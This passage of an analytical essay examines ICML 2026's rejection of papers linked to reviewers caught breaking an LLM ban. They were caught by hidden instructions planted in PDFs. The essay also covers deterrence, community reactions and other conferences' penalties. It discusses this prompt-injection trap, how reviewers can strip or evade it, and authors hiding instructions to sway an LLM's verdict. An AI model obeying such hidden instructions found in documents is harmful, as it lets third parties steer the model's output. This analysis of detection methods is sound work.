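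They also claim that minimising the average cost is easy, because a linear program that allows fractions of papers has the same best solution as the problem with whole papers. Their own three-paper example contradicts this. The linear program keeps half of each paper, for an average cost of 1/2, but the lowest possible average with whole papers is 2/3. Their algorithm then keeps only the papers that the program accepts in full, so it would reject all three. Minimising the average with whole papers is also NP-hard, again by reduction from exact cover.

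Li, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Accept More, Reject Less*, tested submission caps on 11 years of ICLR data and found that a conference could save up to 19 per cent more papers by choosing more carefully which ones to reject. For 2027, however, ICLR has a cap of 20 and rejects excess submissions at random.

### What carries over to reviewing misconduct

The impossibility result does not show that ICML had to reject the co-authors' papers. When Ben exceeds a submission cap, the violation is having too many papers, so the conference can end it only by removing some. Rejecting papers does not undo a breach of the LLM policy, so ICML could have penalised Ben in another way.

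Co-authors can also learn in advance that one of them is over a submission cap, whereas Chen had no warning of Ben's breach. Chen can ask Ben how many papers he is submitting, and ICLR flags excess submissions when authors register their abstracts, so they have time to withdraw some before it rejects any.

The result does apply once a conference has decided that Ben must lose a paper. If he wrote all his papers with other people, someone else will lose one too. But the conference can choose the paper whose loss harms others least, and the March rule did not allow that. Suppose Ben submitted two papers, one that he wrote alone and one with Chen, who had no other submission, and was the nominee for both. ICML's rule required it to reject both. If it had rejected only the solo paper, Ben would have lost half of his submissions and Chen would have lost nothing.

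## Was losing a paper proportionate to the violation?

Even if Ben had written his paper alone, so that nobody else lost anything, ICML's penalty could still have been too heavy for what he did. That depends on how serious it is to use a chatbot after agreeing not to, and on how much an author loses when a conference rejects a paper in March.

### How serious was the offence?

Flagged reviewers had broken a promise, and peer review depends on such promises because reviewers work in private. A conference has to take their word for nearly everything, including that they read the paper. Agarwal and colleagues ended their announcement by saying that the field must protect its members' trust in each other more actively than anything else.

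Some of the flagged reviewers also wronged particular authors. One of ICML's stated aims was to respect people who did not want their papers fed to an LLM, and hidden phrases in a review show that somebody had done this with the PDF. Deleting the review could not undo that. ICML also requires reviewers to keep submissions confidential and protect the authors' ideas. A reviewer who uploaded an unpublished paper to a service that trains on its users' data put those ideas at more risk than one who ran a model on their own computer, but the hidden phrases would look the same in both reviews.

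Some flagged reviews were of papers whose authors had not asked for this protection. ICML's policy also let it assign papers whose authors allowed LLM use to reviewers who were barred from it. Those authors had already accepted that a reviewer might show their work to an LLM, at least one with privacy safeguards, so they had less reason to object. ICML has not published how many of the 795 flagged reviews fell into each group.

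This also weakens a popular charge of hypocrisy. One Hacker News commenter was amazed that so many people wanted only humans to assess their papers and "would not extend the same courtesy to others". The charge fits a reviewer whose own paper required Policy A, but other flagged reviewers' papers may well have allowed LLMs.

The essay *AI's Latest Casualty* locates the main harm elsewhere, in reviewers secretly handing their judgement to a machine. Authors have to stand behind their papers, and the essay argues that reviewers should have to stand behind their verdicts. It grades AI use on five levels:

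1. correcting grammar and wording
2. drafting boilerplate remarks
3. explaining an equation or summarising literature
4. suggesting flaws that the reviewer then checks
5. writing the review, with its recommendation

Policy A banned all five levels of AI use. The fifth is far worse than the first, but a reviewer could have produced a match at either level by giving the LLM the paper.

Kim and colleagues randomly assigned a subset of papers and reviewers to Policy A or to Policy B, which let reviewers use LLMs in limited ways. On average, the policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, although reviews under Policy B were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer.

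The experiment does not show that the flagged reviews were harmless. It compared two policies, and many people in both groups broke theirs. In a follow-up survey, 22.5 per cent of Policy A respondents reported using an LLM, and 36.5 per cent of Policy B respondents reported at least one use that their policy expressly prohibited. The average effect could also be close to zero because careless reviews helped some papers and hurt others. Still, nobody has shown that the offence changed which papers ICML accepted, so the case for calling it serious rests on honesty and consent.

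### Should intentions have mattered?

ICML applied strict liability, holding flagged reviewers responsible for a breach without judging their intentions. It made no exception for reviewers who had misread or forgotten which policy applied to them.

Conferences routinely use strict liability. If a paper exceeds the page limit, nobody asks whether the authors miscounted or hoped to get away with it. Such rules are easy to apply, and they don't reward the person with the best excuse. ICML also had no good way to verify most excuses.

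But the heavier the penalty, the harder it is to ignore intentions. Most drivers accept a parking fine without proof that they meant to overstay, but very few would accept a prison sentence on that basis. A rejected paper falls in between. Since ICML did not try to separate deliberate cheats from confused volunteers, its penalty has to be defensible for the most innocent person it was likely to catch. That might be a reviewer who lost track of which policy applied to them, read the paper properly, and asked a chatbot to tidy up one review.

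It is awkward for ICML to decline to judge people's intentions while also accusing them of betraying their colleagues. The organisers wrote of disciplining people who "violate the trust that we all place in the review process", and their rejection notice called the violation a breach of ethics.

### How much did the authors lose?

ICML would probably have rejected most of the 497 papers anyway. ICML (2026) accepted 26.6 per cent of submissions, and at that rate it would have accepted about 132 of the 497.

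These figures are estimates. Leaving the 497 papers out of the total raises the acceptance rate to 27.1 per cent and the number of lost acceptances to about 135. The true number could be lower if people who cut corners in their reviews also write weaker papers. It could be higher if the submission total includes many papers that dropped out before review, since at least some of the 497 got past that stage.

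Rejection on 18 March caused little delay for the 365 papers. NeurIPS accepted abstracts until 4 May and full papers until 6 May, so their authors had seven weeks to submit there, while those who received ordinary ICML rejections on 30 April had less than a week. But the early rejection cost them the chance to answer their reviewers and find out how to improve the paper.

The rejections did delay the other 132 or so. NeurIPS announced its decisions on 24 September, 147 days after ICML. The Conference on Language Modeling was a faster option for papers about language models. Its abstracts were due on 26 March, eight days after the rejections, with full papers due on 31 March and decisions on 8 July (COLM, 2026). But waiting for that decision meant missing the NeurIPS deadline, because conferences generally refuse papers under review elsewhere.

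A defender of ICML wrote on Hacker News that the authors could "just resubmit to the next conference". But another chance at acceptance is worth less than an acceptance. Shaochen Zhong, a computer scientist at Rice University, points out in *Position* that reviewing is noisy. When NeurIPS had two separate teams review the same papers, the two teams agreed most often about clear rejections and much less about borderline papers.

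Suppose a paper has the same probability p of acceptance at ICML and NeurIPS, and the two decisions are independent. Authors who can try both have a chance of 1 − (1 − p)² of getting in by September. Authors who can try only NeurIPS have a chance of p. The difference is

p(1 − p)

For a paper with a 40 per cent chance at each conference, the probability of acceptance by September falls from 64 to 40 per cent. The loss is greatest for papers with a 50 per cent chance at each conference, and tiny for those almost certain to be accepted or rejected.

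How much a few months matter depends on the author. A student applying for jobs over the summer could have listed an ICML paper from the end of April. After the rejection, the student could list only a submission under review until late September, which is a serious problem if a contract or visa runs out in August. A commenter on Hacker News also mentioned the fear that another group will publish the same idea first, and said that newer models overtake many results within months. These worries are plausible, but nobody has reported how many affected authors graduated late or missed a job. ICML did let authors post their papers publicly before review, so they could establish that an idea was theirs without waiting for a conference.

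Losing one or two submissions seems a moderate penalty for a reviewer who let a chatbot write several reviews, since another major deadline was seven weeks away. The penalty is much harsher for someone who used one to polish a single review and lost a paper that ICML would have accepted.

### What did the penalty cost everyone else?

Deleting the flagged reviews protected the authors who had received them. Rejecting the flagged reviewers' own papers gave those authors no further protection and wasted other people's work.

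If 17,886 reviewers each review five or six of 24,661 submissions, each paper gets about four reviews. If all 497 rejected papers had received a full set, ICML would have discarded about 2,000 reviews, roughly two and a half times as many as it flagged. The real number was lower, since Agarwal and colleagues say only that "some" of the papers had all their reviews. Even so, most of the people who wrote the discarded reviews had probably followed the rules.

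Area chairs, many of them already busy, had to find replacements for the deleted reviews. Mao was overseeing 16 papers, more than at any conference he had served before, and was fitting the work into his weekends. He found that workload hard even without any extra recruiting. The rejections saved some labour later because nobody had to discuss or decide on the 497 papers.

### Did ICML treat like cases alike?

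ICML treated nominees consistently in one respect: a single flagged review was enough to reject any paper they were nominated for. Beyond that, the number of papers a reviewer lost had little to do with how much they had done wrong. These four hypothetical reviewers each wrote six reviews:

| Flagged reviews | Papers that nominated the reviewer | Papers lost | Stayed in the reviewer pool? |
|---|---|---|---|
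| 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | No |

The first reviewer lost twice as many papers as the third, who had wronged six times as many sets of authors. Removal from the reviewer pool did little to correct this. The worst offenders lost their remaining influence over other people's papers and any chance of the free registration that Agarwal and colleagues had promised to the top quarter of reviewers, but removal also excused them from unpaid work they had been trying to avoid.

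The 108 flagged reviewers without an active nomination lost no papers, though some may not have submitted any. The view that nominees owed ICML their reviewing can explain why they were treated differently, but not why the first reviewer in the table lost twice as much as the second.

Only about a quarter of the rejected papers would otherwise have been accepted, so the severity of the penalty also depended on the quality of the reviewer's own research, which is unrelated to the offence.

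The penalty contrasts most sharply with the treatment of reviewers under Policy B. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the organisers agreed when planning the two policies that their top priority was to keep people from delegating the evaluation of papers to LLMs. Yet a Policy A reviewer who had a chatbot improve the wording of a review could lose two papers, while a Policy B reviewer who went against that priority by having one write an entire review lost nothing under the March measures.

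ICML had a practical reason for this. The hidden phrases could not distinguish polishing, which Policy B allowed, from ghostwriting. The organisers had acknowledged in December that permitting polishing would rule out some detection methods. Punishing Policy B reviewers on evidence that fitted permitted use would have been worse. But ICML ended up reserving its heaviest penalty for the violation it could prove most easily, which was not always the most serious one.

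Unequal punishment makes it hard to describe the loss of a paper as the penalty each reviewer's conduct deserved, but it doesn't prove that the penalty was too heavy. A conference can remove the inequality by punishing some people more or others less.

### Would harsher penalties work better?

Some people thought ICML had been too soft. One Hacker News commenter hoped the "frauds" had been banned for life, and argued that students should serve as an example to those who came after them. Others replied that many of the offenders were probably students, who should learn from the experience rather than lose their careers over it. A third group drew on criminology to argue that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than harsh punishment does.

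That claim has good support. The US National Institute of Justice, a government research agency, lists it first in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which is based on a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. In *Deterrence*, Nagin says more precisely that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of what follows.

Nagin relies on five studies of imprisonment. In Richmond, Virginia, longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. Two studies found no drop in offending when young people reached the age at which adult courts could punish them more severely. California's "three strikes" law threatened people with two serious convictions with 25 years or more in prison for a third. It reduced their arrests by about 20 per cent, but its cost probably far exceeded the benefit. By contrast, a randomised trial found that the imminent threat of even a short time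 in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue court fines.

Nagin infers from these results that making punishment more severe has diminishing returns. Replacing a trivial consequence with an unpleasant one changes behaviour, while adding years to an already long sentence does very little. He stresses that people who are caught must face a consequence they dislike, though it "need not be draconian".

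The slogan that certainty beats severity therefore doesn't mean ICML should have let people off. Zhong writes that until very recently, most machine-learning conferences imposed no sanctions on irresponsible reviewers. If reviewers respond to penalties as the people in these studies did, a first real penalty could make a large difference, while going from a rejected paper to a lifetime ban would add little. This extrapolates from crime to peer review, and the research can't show whether losing a paper deters reviewers better than a milder penalty would.

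ICML may have caught between 19 and 70 per cent of the reviewers who broke Policy A. The policy covered at least about 3,200 reviewers, counting those who preferred it and those whom area chairs invited late, and at most about 11,600, if it also covered everyone who would accept either policy. If 22.5 per cent of them used an LLM, as in the survey by Kim and colleagues, between 720 and 2,600 broke the policy. ICML flagged 506. The true share caught may be lower, because offenders had reasons not to answer the survey or not to admit using an LLM.

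Deterrence depends on the perceived risk of being caught, however, and in early 2026 few reviewers had reason to think it was high. In December, the organisers had said only that they planned to use automated tools. Nagin finds that police prevent more crime by being visible than by making arrests afterwards. By analogy, ICML might have prevented more violations by telling every Policy A reviewer that the PDFs contained a trap, although this would also have helped determined cheats avoid it.

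Nagin also describes informal sanctions, such as the disapproval of friends and a loss of standing, which can hurt an offender more than the official punishment. If reviewers dreaded facing their co-authors more than the rejection, ICML could have achieved much of the deterrent effect just by telling co-authors which reviewer had broken the rule.

Commenters disagreed about whether the check would work a second time. One called the method "spent", because anyone who knows about hidden text can remove it. Another answered that people still click on links in scam emails after decades of warnings. Zhong expects the method to catch fewer people as knowledge of it spreads. If he is right, conferences may be tempted to compensate with heavier penalties, but Nagin's evidence suggests that these would be a poor substitute for catching people.

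Punishment can have purposes besides deterrence. The commenter who wanted lifetime bans called them "morally instructive" because they show that a community takes its rules seriously. Another worried that enforcement without consequences wears down the people who enforce the rules. Both are good reasons for a visible penalty, but weaker ones for ending someone's career over one review, especially when ICML had not established that the person meant to cheat.

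### Is desk rejection too blunt?

Zhong does agree with ICML that conferences need some sanction that affects reviewers' own submissions. Polite requests have not worked, and reviewers who treat reviewing as a chore care most about their own papers.

Zhong objects to relying on desk rejection, which he calls "a blunt instrument". It is so harsh that a conference can reasonably use it only for extreme violations with clear evidence, and most bad reviewing is neither extreme nor easy to prove. His examples include reviewers who write "needs more experiments" on every paper, misunderstand basic facts and refuse to reconsider, or raise concerns without supporting them. Such a review may harm authors more than a careful one polished by a chatbot, but no organiser will reject the reviewer's paper over it. He compares desk rejection to a felony charge, and says that peer review also needs equivalents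 of misdemeanours and infractions.

Zhong cites ICML's figures, 1 per cent of reviews and 2 per cent of submissions, as evidence of how little such a penalty can reach. His complaint is mainly that ICML's approach leaves too much bad reviewing unpunished, not that it was unfair to the people it caught. He also argues that lighter penalties are safer, because a mistaken one does less damage than a mistaken rejection. That matters less here, since ICML's evidence made false accusations very unlikely. He acknowledges that he has no experimental results to show that graduated penalties would improve reviewing.

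His test, which reserves desk rejection for violations that are both extreme and verifiable, is still useful for judging what ICML did. The violations in all 795 flagged reviews were verifiable, but nobody knows how many were extreme. ICML treated proof of a violation as if it also proved the violation was extreme.

ICML had one rough measure of how serious a violation was, the number of flagged reviews per person. This number is little evidence of intentions, but it indicates how many other authors a reviewer had let down. ICML used it to decide which reviewers to remove from the pool and could have used it to decide which papers to reject too. If it had rejected papers only when more than half of the nominated reviewer's reviews were flagged, the 51 people over that line could have lost at most 102 papers, instead of the 497 that ICML rejected. It would then have needed a smaller penalty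 for the other 455 people, because otherwise reviewers could have used a chatbot for up to half of their reviews without being penalized.

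## How did researchers and commentators respond?

Most researchers who commented in public seem to have welcomed ICML's effort to catch reviewers who broke the LLM policy. Their views on rejecting papers as a penalty are much less clear, because no one appears to have surveyed them about it. Authors whose papers ICML rejected for this reason have said very little in public.

### How strong was the support?

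Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" for the use of hidden instructions. He said he had worked on peer review for years and had "hardly seen such strong support for anything". He attributed this to people being tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-generated reviews without making any effort.

Shah helped to invent the method and led its use at ICML, so he is not a neutral source. People who approve of a policy may also be more inclined to say so to the person who ran it. But the reaction probably was favourable, because Recht, one of ICML's harshest critics, described it the same way. In his essay of 24 March, republished by Theory of Computing Report, he complained that everyone was "patting themselves on the back" and thanking the committee for its cleverness.

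Early commenters on Hacker News also tended to side with ICML. Many of the 67 comments posted in roughly the first hour praised the method or condemned the reviewers, and only a few blamed the conference. The commenters used pseudonyms, and many may never have submitted a paper to ICML.

The closest thing to an opinion poll is an anonymous survey that Kim and colleagues ran from 5 to 19 July. They invited ICML's reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs, and received 1,486 usable replies, roughly one for every thirteen people eligible. Reviewers who had received ICML's Gold award for good reviewing were more likely to answer. They made up 41 per cent of the reviewers who replied, compared with 25 per cent of all reviewers.

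In the survey, Kim and colleagues asked how reviewers should be allowed to use LLMs, but not about the March penalty or co-authors. They also excluded the people with most reason to object, namely the reviewers whom ICML had caught and authors who had not reviewed. ICML had 76,159 authors and fewer than 20,000 reviewers and chairs, so at least 56,000 authors, nearly three-quarters of the total, could not take part. These would have included most students with a first paper, who had the best complaint against the rule but were too inexperienced to review.

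Some respondents raised enforcement in their own words. Several praised the hidden-text check but thought it was "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get round it. Others suggested penalties for reviews that were poor or clearly written by an LLM, including rejection of the reviewer's own papers and bans of several years. So ICML's penalty had supporters outside the organising team, but Kim and colleagues did not report how many.

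Shah's claim is believable if it means that researchers were glad ICML caught people. But he was talking about the detection strategy, so his remark doesn't show that they supported what happened to Chen. Someone could be delighted that ICML caught Ben and still think that Chen's paper should not have been rejected.

### The authors who lost papers

There are very few first-hand accounts from affected authors. The clearest trace of one is a rejection notice that an anonymous user posted in a Reddit discussion, which had begun when a reviewer found hidden instructions in every paper in their batch. A commenter then copied the notice to Hacker News. The part in circulation does not show whether the poster was the flagged reviewer or a co-author, or what losing the paper meant to them.

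Agarwal and colleagues did not publish any of the messages in which flagged reviewers accepted responsibility. Those messages came from people who had broken the rule, not from their co-authors. Mao, the area chair for one of the rejected papers, wrote about the case under his own name but did not say whether he thought the rejection was fair.

This silence should not be read as agreement. If Chen complained in public, anyone who knew which papers Chen and Ben had written together could work out that Ben was the culprit. Chen might also want to submit the paper to another conference without attaching a scandal to it. A student whose supervisor was the flagged reviewer would have even more to lose by complaining. These motives are guesses, but they would be good reasons for affected co-authors to keep quiet even if they were furious.

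As a result, outsiders have had to make most of the public case for the co-authors. One Hacker News commenter hoped that innocent authors would not be punished for the reviewers' conduct, but few others in that discussion considered them. Most of the debate was about three complaints against the enforcement as a whole: that it relied on a trap, that it enforced rules in a review system already beyond repair, and that it punished unpaid workers for taking shortcuts.

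### Did the hidden instructions treat reviewers as suspects?

The best-known critics of hidden instructions objected to their use at NeurIPS, a few months after the ICML rejections. NeurIPS let reviewers use chatbots for background research but forbade them to upload the papers, and its organisers hid text in the PDFs to catch reviewers who did. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover who had eight papers to review, sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents, and doing so made some of the hidden text visible.

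Auer wrote on LinkedIn that a trap presuming bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on", and that treating reviewers as suspects does not build a healthy culture. He told The Transmitter that he would rather discuss how to use AI in reviewing than prohibit it. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same hidden prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the organisers' copy of one of her own papers. She called the prompt a "poor mechanism" that would not solve the larger problems of peer review.

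Shah replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible", and pointed to the hundreds of ICML reviewers they had exposed. This is a good answer to doubts about whether the method works, but it doesn't address Auer's worry about its effect on honest reviewers.

A better answer to him is that ICML put hidden text in all the papers without singling anyone out, just as a university supervises an exam without accusing every student of cheating. According to Kim and colleagues, 63 per cent of its reviewers, or about 11,000 people, were under Policy A. ICML flagged 506 of them, fewer than one in twenty, and did not accuse the rest.

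Unlike exam supervision, however, ICML's check was covert, and some honest reviewers will dislike having been tested without their knowledge even if they passed. Auer and the organisers both appealed to trust, but Auer wanted organisers to trust reviewers, while the organisers wanted authors to be able to trust them. The organisers thought this required checking that reviewers kept their word. More than a fifth of the Policy A reviewers who answered the survey admitted using an LLM, so authors' trust would often have been misplaced without checks.

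A commenter on Hacker News objected that ICML had used prompt injection itself after threatening to reject all the submissions of any author who tried it. Prompt injection means hiding instructions that change an LLM's output, and it is normally used to attack computer systems. The important difference is that an author who hides instructions wants a better verdict, while ICML only instructed the LLM to include two harmless phrases. But a reviewer who finds hidden text may not be able to tell who put it there.

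That can hurt authors who have done nothing wrong. Auer at first rejected a paper over the hidden text, and changed his mind only after finding similar text in a second paper and reading about it on Reddit. He feared that other reviewers had made the same mistake and never discovered it. The NeurIPS organisers said they were telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise individual papers, but that helps only if the reviewer writes to them. ICML has not reported whether any of its reviewers marked down a paper for this reason. This objection to the method is more concrete than the loss of trust, and organisers could largely address it by telling all reviewers that the conference itself may add hidden text.

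A reviewer could also reasonably worry more about a false accusation at NeurIPS than at ICML. The NeurIPS check's telltale phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write without help. If the text was the same in every paper, as Atito's experience suggests, NeurIPS also lacked ICML's random draw, which made a coincidental match very unlikely.

### Was ICML policing a farce?

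Recht makes a more basic objection, that the reviewing was not worth protecting. ICML's organisers had warned that their systems would become meaningless without trust. Recht replied that the process was "already meaningless" because, whatever the organisers did about LLMs, it would approve a more or less random fifth or quarter of submissions as suitable for a CV.

He also argued that enforcement makes things worse. When a conference responds to each problem with more rules, forms and checks, reviewing becomes more mechanical, and mechanical work is what people are most tempted to give to an LLM. The rules therefore encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. He predicted that next year's reviewers would look for hidden text before uploading a paper. He compared ICML's "witch hunts" with psychology's pursuit of fraud in the 2010s, which in his view produced some enjoyable scandals but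 did not improve the field.

Recht gets several facts wrong. ICML rejected only the papers that had nominated the reviewers it caught, whereas he writes that it rejected all of those reviewers' papers. He also ends by saying that ICML rejected "800 of 33000 papers", although he earlier gave the number as 500; about 800 is the number of flagged reviews. The wrong totals make little difference, because they put the share of papers rejected at 2.4 per cent instead of 2.0. The first mistake matters more because it makes the penalty sound broader than it was.

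None of these corrections affects his main argument, which some evidence supports. The experiment by Kim and colleagues found almost no effect on which papers were accepted, so someone who cares only about acceptances could fairly ask what the ban achieved. Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of the reviews through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, which classified only about half of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written.

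But the same analysis shows that Policy A's ban led many reviewers to change what they did, although many others broke it. Among reviewers ICML had randomly assigned to a policy, Pangram classified 48.2 per cent of the reviews under Policy A as human-written, compared with 35.4 per cent under Policy B. Pangram makes mistakes, but it would have made them in both groups, so they are unlikely to explain the gap.

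Recht also exaggerates when he calls the accepted papers a random subset, since the two teams in the NeurIPS experiment often agreed about the clearly bad papers. Peer review can still do some good even if it is unreliable, and careless reviews would make it less reliable.

Recht's argument makes the rejections harder to justify, though he does not mention the co-authors. He says that a paper at ICML is valuable because it goes on a CV. Even if acceptance is largely a lottery, Chen lost a chance at a publication that could have led to a job, and lost it to protect a process that Recht considers worthless.

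His alternative is vague. He wants researchers to talk about what peer review is for, and suggests that "the fix has to arise from spontaneous order" rather than from committees. This would not have helped a program chair in March 2026 who had 795 flagged reviews and authors waiting to answer them, though it may be good advice for the field over ten years.

### Is unpaid reviewing to blame?

The angriest comments against ICML on Hacker News came from someone who thought everyone else had missed the obvious point that the reviews are unpaid. This commenter said the two policies offered a false choice and accused ICML of exploiting people's desperation. They argued that researchers could not boycott the conference because it controlled access to the careers they wanted. In a later comment, they compared reviewers to a poor person whom a rich person invites to steal either bread or beer, to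 argue that both options are bad and the person who set them is at fault.

The complaint about working conditions is widely shared, although the comparison is overdone. Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the reviewing, almost always without pay, and that many are already overburdened. He therefore calls the temptation to automate the work "real". He cites AAAI, another large AI conference, where submissions roughly doubled in a year to nearly 29,000 and the reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 people.

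ICML's own reviewers gave similar explanations. Survey respondents who acknowledged inappropriate or doubtful uses of LLMs often cited too many papers, too little time, and uncertainty about what was acceptable. One wrote that the feeling of being overwhelmed "is probably what drives many reviewers to LLMs in the first place". Other respondents asked for fewer papers per reviewer, a better match between papers and reviewers' expertise, and rewards that would make reviewing feel less like "an unpaid tax on doing research". Atito made the same point about NeurIPS, saying that people blame reviewers too much because they are "the visible point of failure".

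Several people on Hacker News replied to the commenter. One pointed out that reviewers could have selected a different option on a form, and another that nobody forced them to break their word. Agarwal and colleagues argued more generally in January that authors owe reviews in return for the ones they receive. ICML neither pays reviewers nor charges authors for reviews.

These replies are a good answer to the charge that reviewers had no choice. An overworked reviewer could usually have asked for Policy B. Overwork may explain why Ben used a chatbot, but it doesn't explain why he then affirmed on the form that he had not. Most reviewers with similar workloads also seem to have managed without a chatbot, since 77.5 per cent of the Policy A respondents reported no LLM use. That figure is probably too high, because the survey excluded those who had been caught.

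Overworked students may not have been the main problem. A Hacker News commenter who had served as an area chair at ICML and similar conferences said that graduate students were usually good reviewers, with more time and enthusiasm than senior researchers, and that the worst reviews they had seen came from senior people. ICML has not published the career stages of the 506 flagged reviewers, so nobody outside the organising team can tell whether they were mostly students or senior researchers.

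The objection is more convincing as a claim that ICML shares responsibility. ICML made reviewing compulsory for many authors and refused to reduce the load, so it could expect some people to take shortcuts. That does not excuse Ben, but it is a reason for ICML to lower the workload as well as punish him. It also weakens the case for punishing Chen, who controlled neither Ben's workload nor his honesty.

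### Should ICML have punished careless reviewing instead?

Some reviewers thought ICML was asking the wrong question. The essay *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026* is by a researcher who reviewed under Policy B, won a Gold award, and had a paper rejected at the same conference. It does not discuss the March penalties, but its argument applies to them.

The essay's author used an LLM for the tedious parts of careful reviewing, such as checking whether a paper's results were comparable with the earlier results it cited. This turned up several unfair comparisons that the author would otherwise have missed. Then one of the author's papers received a review with more than twenty weaknesses, the lowest possible score and the highest possible confidence. A few of the points were legitimate, several were false, and many were too vague to answer. The author suspects that an LLM helped write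 the review, but admits having no proof.

The essay concludes that an LLM amplifies what a reviewer already does. A careful reviewer becomes somewhat better, while a careless or hostile one can produce far more bad criticism that looks respectable. It argues that a ban therefore slows down good reviewers without improving bad ones, and that conferences should instead remove people who repeatedly write destructive reviews, whether or not they used an LLM.

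Many of ICML's reviewers would agree with at least part of this. Kim and colleagues asked which reviewing tasks people should be allowed to do with an LLM, assuming that everyone obeyed the rules. No more than 6.7 per cent of any group (reviewers who had used LLMs, reviewers who had not, and area chairs) wanted to forbid LLMs for every task. Support was strongest for polishing text, understanding the paper and looking up related work, all of which Policy A banned. Some respondents said that unenforceable limits "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Others said that any permitted use would gradually grow and that only a complete ban made sense.

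Recent research has both strengthened and complicated the case for judging the review rather than the tool. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews that well-paid human experts had written and that journal editors and authors had rated unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct. If that holds for machine-learning conferences, an author might get a more useful review from a chatbot than from a tired volunteer.

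In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) tested panels of up to eight LLMs on 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. A single LLM's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another human's did. But LLMs tend to make the same mistakes, so eight of them together scored papers only as well as two or three people. They also missed 33 to 47 per cent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. One reviewer who secretly uses an LLM may therefore do little harm to a paper, but if four do, the paper may get far fewer than four independent opinions.

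Neither study removes the objection to what Ben did. If he promised the authors a human reader and had a machine write the review instead, he broke his promise even if the review was excellent. A rule against careless reviewing would not cover the broken promise.

Such a rule would also be harder to enforce fairly. ICML could search a review for two phrases without judging the review's quality, but punishing carelessness would require that judgement. A long list of weaknesses with a low score could be either hostile or correct. For example, the essay's author built a tool that writes deliberately destructive reviews and tried it on a paper that NeurIPS had selected for a talk in 2025. The resulting review looked plausible enough to have got the paper rejected.

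ICML already asks area chairs to rate reviews from 0 to 6, with the lowest grade for reviews that are generic, short and dismissive, or apparently written entirely by an LLM. Basing penalties on those ratings would spare a careful reviewer who had used an LLM only to polish some sentences, and would penalize a Policy B reviewer who had a chatbot do the whole review. Co-authors might still lose their papers, though. Some of the survey respondents who wanted to judge reviews by their quality also wanted conferences to reject bad reviewers' own papers. Under that rule, Chen would lose the paper for Ben's carelessness rather than for his LLM use.

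## What do other conferences do, and which other penalties were available?

CVPR rejected papers over their authors' reviewing a year before ICML did, and other AI conferences soon adopted similar rules. Under all of these rules, innocent co-authors can lose a paper. But most of the other conferences either give the reviewer a chance to fix the problem or reserve rejection for extreme cases, and none is known to have rejected as many papers as ICML.

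### Where the penalty came from

For its 2025 meeting, CVPR required nearly all authors to review and let area chairs flag a review as "highly irresponsible". CVPR's examples included one-sentence reviews, LLM-generated reviews, and reviews that missed a substantial part of the paper. Area chairs were to use the flag sparingly, and never just because a reviewer had misunderstood something or disagreed with them. The program chairs investigated each flagged or missing review and decided whether to reject the reviewer's own submissions.

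CVPR also banned LLMs from almost every part of reviewing, even translation, so its rule was about as strict as Policy A. But its organisers believed that nobody could yet be certain an LLM had written a review, so they enforced the rule by judging only whether the review was highly irresponsible. If Ben had read a CVPR paper carefully and used a chatbot to polish his comments, he would have broken the ban, but CVPR probably wouldn't have rejected his own papers.

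CVPR rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted. Zhong (2026), who proposes a credit system in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, writes that CVPR mostly used the penalty against reviewers who had abandoned their duties altogether. Of the 497 papers ICML rejected, the fair comparison is with the roughly 132 that it would probably have accepted otherwise, which is about seven times CVPR's number.

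A little evidence suggests that the threat worked. According to *Opening remarks from CVPR 2025*, a report by the computer-vision company Voxel51, the share of reviews rated "below expectations" fell from 9 to 6 per cent. But CVPR had changed who did the reviewing at the same time. The share of reviewers recognised as outstanding also rose from 2 to 6 per cent, so the organisers may have become more generous.

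CVPR tightened the rule for 2026. It now counted reviews "substantially assisted" by an LLM as highly irresponsible, and missing the deadline was enough to put all of a reviewer's papers at risk. But CVPR also promised to warn the co-authors of late reviewers that their paper was in danger. At ICML, Chen never got such a warning in time to act on it. CVPR can give this warning because its organisers can see when a review is missing, whereas ICML could not find a hidden phrase until Ben had submitted his review.

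### Warnings at NeurIPS and ICLR

NeurIPS introduced two penalties in 2025, which *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*, by Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, describes as lessons from other conferences. The idea for one of them, withholding reviews, came from KDD. Late reviewers could not see the reviews of their own papers until they had finished their work, and neither could their co-authors. A team could lose up to the first five days of its time to reply.

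The NeurIPS 2025 program chairs adopted desk rejection from CVPR, but as a last resort. Area chairs flagged poor reviews, and the reviewer had to fix them. The reviewer's papers could be rejected only if serious problems remained and the program chairs confirmed them. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports "11 unfortunate cases" in which the chairs reversed a decision because a co-author had been grossly negligent. The main track had 21,575 submissions.

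The organisers considered this a success. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* extends both penalties to area chairs for 2026 and adds possible bans from future meetings. The Scientific Integrity Chair and an Ethics Board review cases involving area chairs, so the program chairs do not act alone.

NeurIPS (2026) forbids reviewers in its main track to share submissions with any "unsanctioned" LLM. Some of them could use a sanctioned one, which was built into the reviewing website as part of an experiment. The evaluations and datasets track allows no LLM use, and NeurIPS warns reviewers in that track that serious violations could lead to the rejection of their associated submissions. NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers, but has not said how many reviewers these exposed or what happened to those reviewers' papers.

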